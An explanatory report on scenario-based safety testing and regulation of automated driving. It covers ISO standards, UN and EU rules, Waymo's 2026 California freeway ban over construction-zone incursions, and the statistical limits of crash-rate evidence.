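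ISO 34502 gives guidance on scenario-based safety evaluation during development. According to BSI's *Scenario based safety evaluation framework*, it applies only to limited-access highways, such as motorways, and excludes misuse and cybersecurity. BSI's *Scenario evaluation and test case generation* describes a related standard, ISO 34505, for evaluating test cases. Its criteria include how common, critical and complex a scenario is, and how well the tests cover the system's requirements and intended operating conditions. However, a set of tests can cover every requirement and still find only a small part of the failure region.

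### UN and EU rules in late 2026

The UN's June 2026 vote covered two texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26, and neither is automatically binding everywhere. Under a treaty notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, Regulation No. 185 counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the member countries object, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, each country must start its own process to adopt all or part of Global Technical Regulation No. 26, or give notice of why it can't.

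Both texts require a *safety case*, a structured document of claims, arguments and evidence. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but the rules don't prescribe fixed test procedures. They also don't set a single performance figure, as Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes of the draft. The manufacturer therefore has to justify its own stopping rule to whoever reviews the safety case. It must combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and keep monitoring its vehicles after release, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Monitoring can reveal failures in situations that no logical scenario included, but only after the cars are on the road.

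The EU's own approval rules, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), require manufacturers to describe their acceptance criteria and the scenarios they selected. The scenarios include ordinary traffic, equipment failures and critical scenarios, which can be very unlikely. The 2022 wording defines a risk as unreasonable if the overall level of risk is higher than for a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A search can help find critical scenarios, but judging the overall level of risk requires a rate.

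An amendment that took effect on 24 March 2026 lifted the limit on how many automated valet parking vehicles authorities can approve, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). The amendment's recitals, available on the legal site Europalov, call for validating the safety of these parking systems "through selected scenarios" and for changing several definitions to match the UN framework.

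### Waymo's freeway ban

Waymo found that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the cars from the state's freeways. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame six days before the ban. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

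The department called Waymo's cars an "imminent hazard", partly because of "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" despite earlier corrections (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes the earlier incidents. In April, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo said the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The company began updating 3,871 vehicles in June and started to resume freeway driving on 25 June.

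The low crash rate and the ban are consistent because they concern different kinds of failure. Waymo says the November incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so they wouldn't count as injury crashes. Even a failure mode that did injure people could barely change the overall figure. If human drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance and Waymo's cars had 180, another 20 from a new failure mode would change Waymo's result from 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers to 80% fewer.

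An overall rate also averages over very different places. A study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that Waymo's crash rate was 76% below that of human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% below in San Francisco (ABC7 San Francisco, *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*, 2026). The miles also come from many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer of MIT told Sataua that constant changes to the cars and their software make it difficult to draw firm conclusions from past miles.

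The absence of collisions in November is weak evidence that these incidents are harmless. If *N* independent tests produce no collisions, the exact 95% upper bound on the chance of a collision per test is 1 − 0.05^(1/*N*). For the three entries near Burlingame, that chance could still be as high as 63%, even if they were independent. They probably weren't, since cars with the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same closure. Twelve of the 13 entries in the recall report happened on two days, so treating them as 13 independent draws would overstate the evidence they provide.

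The recall report doesn't describe the tests Waymo ran before release, so we can't tell from this case whether Waymo had tested for such closures or whether a different search would have found the problem.

### The evidence each claim needs

A claim that a whole region is safe is the hardest to support, because it covers points that nobody has tested. If 3,000 uniform random tests in the cut-in rectangle all passed, the 95% upper bound on the share of the rectangle that fails would be 0.1%, so the tests could still have missed the buggy patch.

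To claim more than that, the tester has to assume something about the points between the tests. Li and colleagues criticise the common assumption that a car that completes a manoeuvre from one position would also complete it if the test began partway through. Most of the eight autopilots they tested violated this assumption or failed easier tests despite passing harder ones. Li and colleagues conclude that strong enough guarantees are impossible with the current state of the art. Their tests also assume roads without temporary construction sites, so even a perfect result would not support any claim about such sites.

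| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A failure exists | One failing test, from any kind of search, that a more detailed simulator or a physical test confirms and that the software could have avoided |
| These failure modes exist | At least one confirmed failure of each mode, and a stated rule for telling modes apart |
| Few failures belong to unseen modes | Many failures drawn independently from the exposure distribution, with few modes that appear only once |
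| This region is safe | Tests throughout the region, and a justified assumption about how the software behaves between them |
| The failure rate is below a value | Enough independent tests of one software version, drawn from the exposure distribution or correctly weighted, with realistic traffic data and an accurate simulator |
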